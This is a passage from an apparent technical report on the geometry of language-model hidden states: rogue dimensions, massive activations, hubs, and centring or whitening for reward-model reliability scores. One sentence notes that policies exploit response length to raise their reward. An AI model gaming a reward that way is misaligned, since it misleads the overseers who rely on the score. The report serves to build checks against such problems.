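Timkey and van Schijndel found that the few coordinates that dominate the cosine do not dominate the model's word predictions, so a distance based mostly on them may be a poor summary of what the network computes. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer, and the dominant coordinates often had more influence than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

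A large coordinate can have little influence because the network multiplies it by learned weights before using it. If those weights are tiny, a value of 180 hardly affects the output, but it counts in full in a distance formula, which has no such weights. Adding the same amount to every token's score also doesn't change the final softmax's output, so a coordinate that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the predictions.

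*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports a very different result. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, two coordinates have unusually large scaling factors and biases in at least half of the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues set these values to zero in all 12 layers, changing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, and the loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

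The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one coordinate in one late layer, where little or no computation remains. Kovaleva and colleagues changed two coordinates in every layer, so each layer received a damaged input and passed it on. When they zeroed the coordinates in the last layer only, BERT's loss barely changed, which agrees with Timkey and van Schijndel's result. The loss grew as they included more layers. Rogue dimensions can therefore be essential to the computation in earlier layers and nearly useless in the last one.

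Networks can also learn to work without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the two coordinates after training BERT on a task, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) fell by 27.9 points. When they zeroed the coordinates before that training, scores fell by no more than 2.9 points on any task.

Word frequency partly explains these coordinates. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the coordinates' values in BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how common the current token was in the training text. The correlation is strongest in early or middle layers, depending on the coordinate. To test whether the link was causal, they trained three versions of a smaller BERT from the same starting point. In one version, they replaced about half of the common tokens with rare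 ones. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate then lowered MNLI accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points in the version trained on ordinary text.

This supports a causal role for frequency but does not prove it. The version with replaced tokens was a worse model to begin with, as Puccetti and colleagues point out, and had less accuracy to lose. Their third version kept the ordinary words but had about a tenth as many separator tokens, which are among the most common tokens. If frequency alone explained the damage, it should have shrunk there too, but it grew to 31.8 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its rogue dimension because it had only one.

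The most relevant evidence for reward models comes from the last layer of larger models. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the point where the model predicts the next word. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median absolute value was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand.

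In most of the models, these coordinates strongly affected the predictions. Setting all of them to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

Macocco and colleagues traced the effect to common words. When they kept only Pythia-12B's 36 outlier coordinates, the model predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, and most often predicted "the". These coordinates add about 5 to the score of "the", even in passages where the model goes on to predict "States". When a rarer word fits better, the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh this constant addition. The outlier coordinates work this way in five of the eight models.

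Macocco and colleagues found that outlier coordinates have a real function in the last layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel found little sign of one. Macocco and colleagues zeroed dozens of coordinates together, so the effects could add up, and they used other, much larger models. They also chose coordinates by typical size, not by contribution to the cosine. GPT-2 may also resemble OPT-13B, where the outlier coordinates' contributions to the word scores cancel out.

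Puccetti and colleagues found the reverse effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often after they zeroed its outlier coordinates. Macocco and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model and the definition of an outlier. Another possible reason is that Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the coordinates in every layer, and a badly damaged network may predict common words by default.

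A coordinate that is large but nearly constant across hidden states makes them point in more similar directions, which shrinks the uncentred cosine distances between them. It has little effect on Euclidean distance because it nearly cancels when one state is subtracted from another. Macocco and colleagues selected coordinates by size and did not report each one's variance, so their results suggest that uncentred cosine distance will be distorted but don't show whether Euclidean distance will be too.

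### Massive activations and attention sinks

Rogue dimensions stand out across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single very large value in one coordinate at one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they found such values in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

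The coordinates that are large across many tokens need not be the ones that hold massive activations. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates of the first kind in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held a massive activation.

In some models the distinction is less clear. GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that the highest-variance coordinates in their study respond strongly to the first token and to full stops. This probably explains the extreme Euclidean result in GPT-2's layer 9. In sequences of 128 tokens, fewer than 2% of random pairs combine a first token with a later one, but the hidden states in those pairs are so far apart that they can account for almost all the variation in distance.

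Massive activations work like constants stored in the network's hidden states, in that the network depends on their presence but not on their variation. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced each one with its average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%.

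They are closely connected with attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention without carrying much content. A softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to 1, so an attention head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something. The process has several steps:

- A massive activation appears at a token with little content, usually the first.
- The normalisation before the next attention step divides that token's vector by its overall size. Using the average massive values in LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, the division leaves about 55 and −33 in those two coordinates and shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the result as a sparse, nearly constant vector.
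- The token's key vector is therefore almost the same in every text, and the queries of later tokens give it a higher score than other keys.
- The softmax turns the higher score into most of the attention weight. What the head retrieves is also nearly constant, so it adds roughly the same vector to every token.

Rogue dimensions play a similar role in BERT. Puccetti and colleagues showed an example in which many heads attend to the same special tokens from every position. Zeroing the rogue dimensions removed the pattern.

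*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one coordinate in the input of that layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. Once that coordinate passes a certain value, massive activations appear in the output.

Not every model depends on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing test on a wide range of models. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations.

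Several changes to the architecture can remove massive activations. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, which the head could attend to instead of a token. The massive activations disappeared, but the largest values then grew gradually with depth. Owen and colleagues found that the same change failed in a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest value rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Replacing the normalisation layers with a squashing function and controlling the variance of the weights reduced the largest value to 45 with no loss of average accuracy, although attention still concentrated on a few tokens.

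*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* lists gated attention, a more recent approach, among the designs meant to reduce attention sinks. A gate can scale down a head's output directly, so the head relies less on directing attention to a sink token. Even if gates remove massive activations entirely, they may do little to reduce the last layer's rogue dimensions, which help predict common words in many language models.

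### The hidden state at the end of a response

All of these measurements come from language models, vision models and BERT models trained on standard tasks, not from reward models. The nearest equivalent is BERT trained to predict the STS-B similarity ratings, since it also outputs a single number. Kovaleva and colleagues found that its correlation with human ratings fell from 88.8 to 44.7 points when they zeroed two coordinates throughout the trained network, but by only 1.6 points when they zeroed those coordinates before training on the task. An engineer should therefore not zero rogue dimensions inside a finished reward model. Leaving them out of the distance calculation does not affect the reward, which the network still computes from the full hidden state.

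Massive activations are unlikely to affect a score that uses the last layer at the last token. They fade in the final layers of most models that Sun and colleagues studied, and Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer of the eight models they studied. In long texts, massive activations also occur mainly near the beginning, although an end-of-text or end-of-turn marker resembles the low-content tokens where they tend to occur. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that a beginning-of-text marker can have the massive activation instead of the first delimiter.

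Gemma models need a separate check. Owen and colleagues found that the largest values jump in the last layer of Gemma-7B and increase with depth in several Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models. In two Gemma-3 models, massive activations also occur at ordinary words such as "polished".

Massive activations are a bigger problem for an engineer who averages an intermediate layer over all tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one is about 2,557 in almost any text, so it adds about 2,557/T to the average over T tokens. This is about 10 for a 250-token text and 2.6 for a 1,000-token text, while ordinary values are around 0.2. Distances between such averages would depend heavily on text length, which is one of the features that policies exploit to raise their reward.

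The hidden state used by the reward head is more likely to contain rogue dimensions than massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found that fixed parameters near the output produce the large values in rogue dimensions in most of the language models they studied. Preference training may change those parameters, but it does not directly penalise an offset. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the same kinds of tokens in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, which suggests that such features can persist through further training.

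In the experiments on language models, the last token could be any word, so some of the variance came from differences between tokens. A reward model that reads the same end marker after every response doesn't have this source of variance. A coordinate that separates full stops from other tokens would be almost constant at the end marker, so it would affect cosine distance but hardly affect Euclidean distance. The r² values from Wikipedia text may therefore overstate the problem for Euclidean scores.

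This advantage disappears if some responses lack the marker. A response cut off at the length limit ends with an ordinary word or part of one. That last token alone may put the hidden state far from the reference set, and the reliability score would then flag the response for being cut off.

Different types of final normalisation affect rogue dimensions differently. Llama and Qwen models divide the hidden state by its root mean square and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The division doesn't change the vector's direction, so it doesn't affect cosines, but the gains can shrink a rogue dimension or create one. Pythia uses an older type that also adds a learned bias to each coordinate. A large gain multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of a coordinate, while a large bias shifts only the mean.

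Macocco and colleagues found that 16 of the 36 outlier coordinates in Pythia-12B have unusually large gains in the final normalisation, and 20 have unusually large biases. In Llama-8B, the large values seem to come only from the last feed-forward network, so they should already be present before the normalisation. The Pythia result fits poorly with Machina and Mercer's finding that the final normalisation makes the hidden states of large Pythia models more isotropic. Both findings could be true if the normalisation evens out most of the space while enlarging a few coordinates.

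An engineer can check a particular reward model by collecting the hidden states that enter the reward head for the reference set, then computing each coordinate's mean and standard deviation σᵢ. The check also uses the coordinate's weight wᵢ in the reward head. A large mean suggests that cosines are compressed, and a large σᵢ⁴ relative to the sum of σᵢ⁴ over all coordinates suggests that Euclidean distance depends heavily on that coordinate. The product wᵢσᵢ is how much the coordinate typically moves the reward. If σᵢ is large and wᵢσᵢ is close to zero, the coordinate can determine which responses look unfamiliar while having almost no direct effect on their rewards.

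## Why do some points become near neighbours of almost everything?

Cones and rogue dimensions both come from particular directions, but hubs can form even when the hidden states have no shared offset and the same variance in every direction. With thousands of dimensions, a point slightly closer than usual to the mean can be a near neighbour of hundreds of points that have little in common with it. This is a problem for a k-nearest-neighbour score, which treats a nearby reference response as a sign that the candidate is familiar.

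### Counting neighbours

The k-occurrence of a point is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k. A hub has a k-occurrence far above k, and an anti-hub has a k-occurrence at or near zero.

Take five points in a plane, with k = 1:

| Point | Position | Nearest neighbour | 1-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
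| O | (0, 0) | A | 4 |
| A | (2, 0) | O | 1 |
| B | (0, 2.1) | O | 0 |
| C | (−2.2, 0) | O | 0 |
| D | (0, −2.3) | O | 0 |

O is a hub, and B, C and D are anti-hubs. The nearest-neighbour relation is one-sided here, because O is B's nearest neighbour but B is not the nearest neighbour of any point.

The usual measure of hubness for a whole set is k-skewness, the skewness of the k-occurrences. It equals the average cubed deviation of the k-occurrences from their mean, divided by the cube of their standard deviation. The deviations here are 3, 0, −1, −1 and −1, so the average cube is 4.8, the standard deviation is 1.55 and the k-skewness is 1.29. A symmetric distribution has a k-skewness of 0, and the value is large when a few points have very high k-occurrences.

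In low dimensions, geometry keeps hubs small. According to *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010), one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three dimensions, and the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a point at the origin can have 8,192 others 2 units away from it, one in each direction along every axis. The outer points are at least 2.83 units from each other, so the central point is the nearest neighbour of all 8,192.

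### Distance concentration

Distance concentration is the tendency of all pairwise distances to become nearly equal as the dimension grows. Suppose the points are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of d coordinates. The difference between two points in any one coordinate has variance 2. The squared distance is the sum of the d squared differences, so it has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The distances themselves cluster near √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is.

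For d = 300, the distances cluster around 24.5. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, sampled 10,000 such distances, and none was below 20. For d = 4096, the distances cluster around 90.5, and the nearest of 10,000 other points is typically about 87 units away, only 4% closer than the average point. A small change to a hidden state can therefore change which point is its nearest neighbour.

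Real hidden states have unequal variances, which weakens distance concentration. For a Gaussian, the relative spread of the distances depends on the effective number of directions that IsoScore uses rather than the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates but only 20 effective directions, distances vary by about 16% around their average, compared with 1% if the variances were equal. A rogue dimension that supplies most of the variance can therefore prevent the distances from concentrating.

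### Why points near the mean become hubs

Let y be a fixed point and X a random point from a distribution with mean μ. The squared distance between them is

‖X − y‖² = ‖X − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖² − 2(X − μ) · (y − μ)

The last term averages to zero because X − μ does. The first averages to V, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. So

E‖X − y‖² = V + ‖y − μ‖²

A point's average squared distance to the whole set is its squared distance from the mean plus the set's total variance. The variance is the same for every point, so points nearer the mean have a smaller average. This holds for any distribution with finite variance, including one in three dimensions. But thousands of points in three dimensions are so dense that each has neighbours in its own small region, and a point near the mean is a near neighbour only of the points around it.

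In high dimensions, no point has such a region to itself. For the Gaussian above, the squared distance from a point x to a possible neighbour y is

‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y

The ‖x‖² term is the same for every y, so it does not affect which points are nearest to x. The ‖y‖² term has a standard deviation of √(2d), and the −2x · y term has one of about 2√d. About a third of the variance in squared distance from x therefore comes from ‖y‖², the squared distance of y from the mean. Because ‖y‖² does not depend on x, a point with a small ‖y‖² is more likely to appear in every point's neighbour list.

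Moving an ordinary point 3% closer to the mean is enough to turn it into a hub. With 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a typical point lies 64 units from the mean, and about 9 points lie within 61.8 units. If k = 10, the Gaussian approximation gives a point at 61.8 units an expected k-occurrence of roughly 500, compared with 0.8 for a point at 64 units and 0.04 for one at 64.7.

Radovanović and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 random points with k = 5:

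| Dimensions | k-skewness, Gaussian | k-skewness, uniform in a cube | Correlation of k-occurrence with distance from the mean, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 2.06 | 1.54 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 19.21 | 5.45 | −0.87 |

Radovanović and colleagues also proved a theorem about Gaussian data that compares a point at the expected distance from the mean with a point closer to the mean. Once the number of dimensions, d, is large enough, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data grows with d. If the second point is two standard deviations closer, the gap is about 0.59 for d = 3 and 0.96 for d = 100, while the spread of distances from either point stays near 0.85. The theorem covers only average distances, and they left open how to derive k-occurrences from these in a finite number of dimensions. *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional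 Spaces* (2018) later derived a formula for the k-occurrence of a given point.

Deleting the hubs does not help, because the next most central points then become hubs (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026, *GICDM*). Enlarging the reference set is not a practical solution either. In theory, hubs disappear if the number of points grows without limit while the dimension stays fixed, but in hundreds of dimensions this would take far more points than any real data set contains.

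### High dimension is not enough

High-dimensional geometry and distance concentration do not always produce hubs. Salvy and colleagues sampled 20,000 points evenly from the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions and found none. Distances between points on a sphere also concentrate in high dimensions, but every point is equally far from the mean, so the derivation above gives no point an advantage. Nielsen and colleagues therefore claim too much when they attribute harmful hubs to distance concentration alone. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) overstates the case further by claiming that hubs arise from high-dimensional geometry whatever the distribution.

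For the same reason, Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs in Gaussian data with mean zero when they used cosine distance, which ignores length and so treats the points as if they lay evenly on a sphere. Hidden states in a cone instead crowd onto one side of the sphere. This moves the mean towards that side, so the points nearest the cone's axis are closest to the mean and can become hubs even under cosine distance.

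Salvy and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which they credit to Low and colleagues (2013). A point usually has more neighbours on the side where the data are denser, so its nearest neighbour tends to lie in that direction, and k-occurrences build up in dense regions. For a single round Gaussian, this explanation and the derivation from the mean predict the same points, because density is highest at the mean. The density explanation also works for data with several dense regions, where there may be no points near the overall mean.

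### Intrinsic dimension and cluster centres

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is roughly the smallest number of coordinates needed to reproduce the distances between its points. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates the data come with, because coordinates often carry overlapping information. Across 50 real data sets, including medical measurements, gene activity and text, Radovanović and colleagues found that k-skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension.

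The 0.80 may be partly circular, because they estimated intrinsic dimension from distances to nearest neighbours, and hubs can inflate such estimates. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found this problem in the input embedding tables of language models. Suppose most token vectors have length ρ and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Two of them are then about 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from a very short vector. A group of very short vectors can therefore be the nearest neighbours of most other tokens, all at nearly the same distance, which produces a high estimate.

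The estimated intrinsic dimension of the Pythia models' tables rose from 27 to 122 as the models grew from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimate stayed between 10 and 17 at every size. The hidden states a reward head reads are unlikely to include a group of vectors this short, because the final normalisation usually gives those states similar lengths. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust an intrinsic dimension estimated from data that contain hubs.

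Radovanović and colleagues avoided this problem with a shuffling experiment, which doesn't need an estimate. They shuffled the values of each coordinate separately across the points. Each coordinate keeps its distribution but loses its connection with the others, so the intrinsic dimension rises to the full number of coordinates. In one data set with 216 coordinates, k-skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49, and it rose considerably in most of the other high-dimensional sets. This is good evidence that hubness depends on how many independent ways the data vary. A set of hidden states with 4,096 coordinates may therefore have far fewer hubs than Gaussian data with the same number of coordinates.

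Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. In the same set of 216 coordinates, k-occurrence had a correlation of only −0.11 with distance from the overall mean, but −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster centre. The comparison somewhat favours clusters, because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. In a mixed reference set, each kind of response may therefore have its own hubs.

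### Hubs among the hidden states of language models

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three collections: novels (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and a mix of web text, code and papers (Pile10k). Each passage started and ended at a random point in a text. For each passage, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token, the position a reward head usually reads. They set k to 10 and counted a passage as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100, ten times the average.

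These are the results for Pile10k. Length-normalised Euclidean distance ranks neighbours exactly as cosine distance does.

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean | Hubs, length-normalised | Largest k-occurrence, Euclidean | Largest k-occurrence, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 156 | 887 | 455 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 201 | 2,723 | 596 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 180 | 700 | 707 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 34 | 279 | 164 |
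| OLMo-7B | 41 | 41 | 220 | 220 |

Pythia's 404 hubs are 0.8% of the passages, but they fill about 15% of the places in the neighbour lists. OLMo's 41 hubs fill only 1%. All five models have hubs, but the problem is much worse in some than others, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

Length-normalisation removes more than half of the hubs in Pythia and Llama, which suggests that many hidden states become hubs because they are unusually short. It changes almost nothing in OLMo and OPT, which would happen if their hidden states already had nearly equal lengths, since normalising would then scale all distances by about the same factor.

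For Mistral, the paper reports that length-normalisation raises the k-skewness from 43.26 to 70.69 while the number of hubs falls from 292 to 201. The increase is probably an error, because the paper gives the same 70.69 for all three collections, and this is the value that would result if ten passages were neighbours of all 50,000. Given the reported number and size of the hubs and a largest k-occurrence of 596, the k-skewness could be at most about 59. The sharp fall in the largest k-occurrence suggests that the true k-skewness fell too.

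Nielsen and colleagues read some of the neighbour lists and found hubs listed as neighbours of unrelated texts. One of Pythia's hubs on Pile10k, a fragment of a reference list about packing boxes, is among the ten nearest neighbours of a passage about a former communication student and of another about an eviction from church land. The researchers conclude that these hubs are a nuisance and that anyone comparing hidden states this way should correct for them, for example with mutual proximity or local scaling. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019) implemented both methods in the software package *scikit-hubness*.

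The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because it consists of a few examples per model that the researchers judged by topic. A language model uses the hidden state at the last token to predict the next word, so two passages on different topics can have similar hidden states if similar words come next. The reference-list fragment breaks off just before a year, and the passage about the student in the middle of a university's name. Some of these neighbours may therefore be alike in which words are likely to come next. That similarity would still be useless for a reliability score, because it has nothing to do with whether a reward is right.

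Training increases the number of hubs. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the test on earlier versions of Pythia, which has 4,096 coordinates throughout:

| Training step | Hubs on Pile10k, Euclidean | Hubs on Pile10k, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 77 | 71 |
| 16,000 | 324 | 183 |
| 64,000 | 484 | 152 |
| 143,000 (final) | 404 | 156 |

At step 512, Pythia had no hubs on any of the three collections, so a large number of coordinates does not produce hubs by itself. Hubs were probably absent because the hidden states varied in only a few independent ways early in training. After step 16,000, the number of hubs rose further under Euclidean distance but not after length-normalisation, so the later increase probably came from growing differences in the hidden states' lengths.

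### Frequent words are harmless hubs

A language model predicts the next token by comparing a passage's hidden state with the tokens' output vectors, not with the hidden states of other passages. Nielsen and colleagues use 1 − p as the distance between a passage and a token, where p is the probability that the token comes next.

The distances between a passage and the tokens that could follow it, measured as 1 minus each token's probability, provably do not concentrate unless the probabilities become almost equal. Distances concentrate only if their variance vanishes relative to their squared average. With v tokens in the vocabulary, the probabilities for a passage add up to 1, so the average distance is always 1 − 1/v. The variance is the average squared difference between the probabilities and 1/v, and it stays above zero as long as the model gives some tokens higher probabilities than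 others. Adding dimensions therefore does not make the distances concentrate.

Hubs appear anyway, and they are much larger than those among passages. On Pile10k, Pythia has 540 hub tokens, and the largest is among the ten most probable next tokens for 11,715 of the 50,000 passages. The k-skewness is above 40 for every model and collection. This is further evidence that hubs do not require distance concentration.

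The largest hubs are line breaks, commas and words like "the" and "and". Among Pythia's hub tokens, k-occurrence on Pile10k has a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that collection. When a hub was Pythia's most probable next token, the prediction was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. These hubs are harmless because common words come next very often, and removing them would make the predictions worse.

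A high k-skewness is not a fault in itself. If a reference set contained hundreds of nearly identical refusals, the most typical one would be close to the others because it resembles them. A hub distorts a distance score when it doesn't resemble the responses that have it as a neighbour, and checking this requires reading some of those responses.

### From 20-word passages to full responses

The passages in this experiment differ from a reward model's inputs in several ways that could change the number of hubs. For example, each passage ends at an arbitrary word rather than a fixed end marker. Hidden states at a fixed end marker probably vary less, so they may have a lower intrinsic dimension and fewer hubs.

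The passages also have the same length and are mostly unrelated, whereas responses range from one line to several pages, and best-of-n sampling produces many responses to a single prompt. If the responses to one prompt form a cluster, a reference response near its centre could be a neighbour of nearly all of them, however much they differ in quality.

The experiment also didn't include preference training. Pythia's hubs changed a great deal during ordinary training, so the counts for a language model may not hold for a reward model built from it. Training the model to output a single number could make its hidden states vary in fewer ways, or it could leave most of the geometry unchanged.

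Nielsen and colleagues also counted neighbours within one set, while a reliability score uses the neighbours of new candidates in a separate reference set. A test on a reward model should therefore count how often each reference response is among the k nearest neighbours of the policy's responses. The average count is k times the number of candidates divided by the number of reference responses. With 10,000 candidates, 2,000 reference responses and k = 10, the average is 50, so a reference response that appears 500 times, ten times the average, is a hub by Nielsen and colleagues' standard. The test should also identify reference responses that never appear. These anti-hubs are often far from their own k-th neighbours, so they can look like outliers even though they belong to the reference set.

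## What do centring, standardising, length-normalising and whitening change?

An engineer can measure an offset, oversized coordinates and unequal lengths on the reference set and remove them before computing a distance, without changing the reward. Each correction removes a different defect, and most also remove information.

### The corrections as formulas

As before, μ is the mean of the reference hidden states, S is their covariance matrix and σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. Two of the corrections also need the principal components u₁, u₂, …, the uncorrelated directions that IsoScore uses. The variances of the states along these directions are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ….

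| Correction | Formula | Defect it removes | Defects that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | h − μ | Offset | Unequal scale, correlation, unequal length |
| Standardisation | (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ for each i | Offset, unequal scale of coordinates | Correlation, unequal length |
| Length-normalisation | h / ‖h‖ | Unequal length | Offset, unequal scale, correlation |
| Removing the top D components | (h − μ) − Σⱼ (uⱼ · (h − μ)) uⱼ, for j = 1 to D | Offset, the D directions with the most variance | Unequal scale among the other directions, unequal length |
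| Whitening | W(h − μ), where W S Wᵀ = I | Offset, unequal scale, correlation | Unequal length, anything that a mean and covariance don't describe |

Centring leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. It usually brings the mean cosine close to 0, but it also turns the reference mean into the zero vector, which has no direction. The cosine distance from a candidate to the mean is then undefined, so centring helps cosine only for comparing individual responses with each other.

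In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed removing the top components from word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. They found that the vectors shared an offset between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. After centring, most vectors still had much of their remaining length in about 8 of 300 dimensions. Their rule of thumb is to remove about d/100 components, where d is the number of dimensions, which would be about 41 for a hidden state with 4,096. Their printed algorithm projects the uncentred vector onto the top components, which adds a constant offset back in, but the formula in the table avoids this.

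Deleting a direction removes every deviation along it from the distance. In the three-coordinate example from the first section, the top component is the first coordinate. Without it, candidate A, which is 10 units from the mean, has a distance of 0. Standardisation gives A a distance of 2.

Many different matrices W whiten the same data. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested five. The most common, PCA whitening, rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each by √λⱼ. Another, ZCA whitening, then rotates the data back, which gives W = S^(−1/2). The choice makes no difference to a distance score. Any W that satisfies W S Wᵀ = I also satisfies WᵀW = S⁻¹, so

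‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)

The right-hand side does not depend on the choice of W, and when y = μ, its square root is the Mahalanobis distance. Two of the five formulas use the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix and, as printed, omit the division by each coordinate's standard deviation, so they whiten only data that are already standardised.

The mean, standard deviations and covariance should all come from the reference set, even when an engineer uses them to transform new responses. Suppose training moves all of a policy's hidden states 10 units in the same direction. Centring the new responses on their own mean would remove the shift that the score should detect.

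### The order of the steps

Centring and length-normalisation give different neighbours depending on which comes first. Take a reference set with mean (10, 0) and three responses, P = (11, 1), Q = (14, 4) and R = (10, 1). These are the angles between them:

| Pair | Length-normalising first | Centring first |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 10.8° | 0° |
| P and R | 0.5° | 45° |

If the engineer normalises first, P's nearest neighbour is R. Centring afterwards does not change this, because it shifts all points equally and keeps the Euclidean distances between them the same. If the engineer centres first, the deviations from the mean are (1, 1), (4, 4) and (0, 1), and after normalising, P's nearest neighbour is Q.

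Centring before length-normalising removes the cone, but the normalising then discards each response's distance from the mean. P and Q become the same point, although Q is four times as far from the mean. This may not matter when comparing topics, but a reliability score depends on that distance. Normalising first keeps part of the distance, but angles are then measured inside the cone.

The final normalisation in Llama and Qwen models includes a form of length-normalisation, so some length-normalisation always happens before any centring.

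Applying an invertible linear transformation to every hidden state before whitening doesn't change the whitened distances, because the covariance changes to match. Standardising before whitening is therefore redundant, except that it makes the computation numerically safer. Length-normalisation is not linear, so it matters whether it comes before or after whitening.

The order also matters when removing top components. In raw hidden states, the top components mostly align with the rogue dimensions. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so the top components then align with the largest groups of correlated coordinates.

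### Where standardisation and whitening part

In the three-coordinate example, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so standardisation and whitening give the same distances. With correlated coordinates, the distances can differ greatly. For example, two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99 have variance 1.99 along the line where they are equal and 0.01 along the line where one is the negative of the other.

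| Point | Distance from the mean, standardised | Distance from the mean, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | √(2 / 1.99) = 1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | √(2 / 0.01) = 14.1 |

Standardisation changes nothing here, because both standard deviations are already 1. But the coordinates nearly always move together, so (1, 1) is an ordinary point, while the reference set has almost no points near (1, −1).

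Standardisation also counts the same deviation twice in the distance for (1, 1), because the two coordinates are almost copies of each other. If 100 coordinates all rose with response length, a standardised squared distance would count length about 100 times, while whitening would count it about once.

Whitening divides each direction by its own standard deviation, so it enlarges the directions that vary least. According to *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020), people recommend whitening partly because models then capture more of what low-variance directions contribute. Those directions may hold signal, but they may just as easily hold noise. For example, the difference between two coordinates could be nearly constant over good code and change only when the code fails to run, which would be useful signal. Noise can come from rounding,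 because many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values near 50 are 0.25 apart. If a direction includes a coordinate with values near 50 and has a standard deviation far below 0.1, most of its variation may be rounding error, and whitening gives that error the same weight as the variation in any other direction.

After whitening, all directions contribute equally to the average squared distance, so noise can make up most of it. If 500 of 4,096 directions are useful, the other 3,596 account for 88% of the average squared distance.

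Whitening also amplifies small errors in the estimated covariance. If the true correlation in the example is 0.99 but the engineer estimates 0.995, the whitened distance of (1, −1) becomes 20 instead of 14.1, while that of (1, 1) hardly changes.

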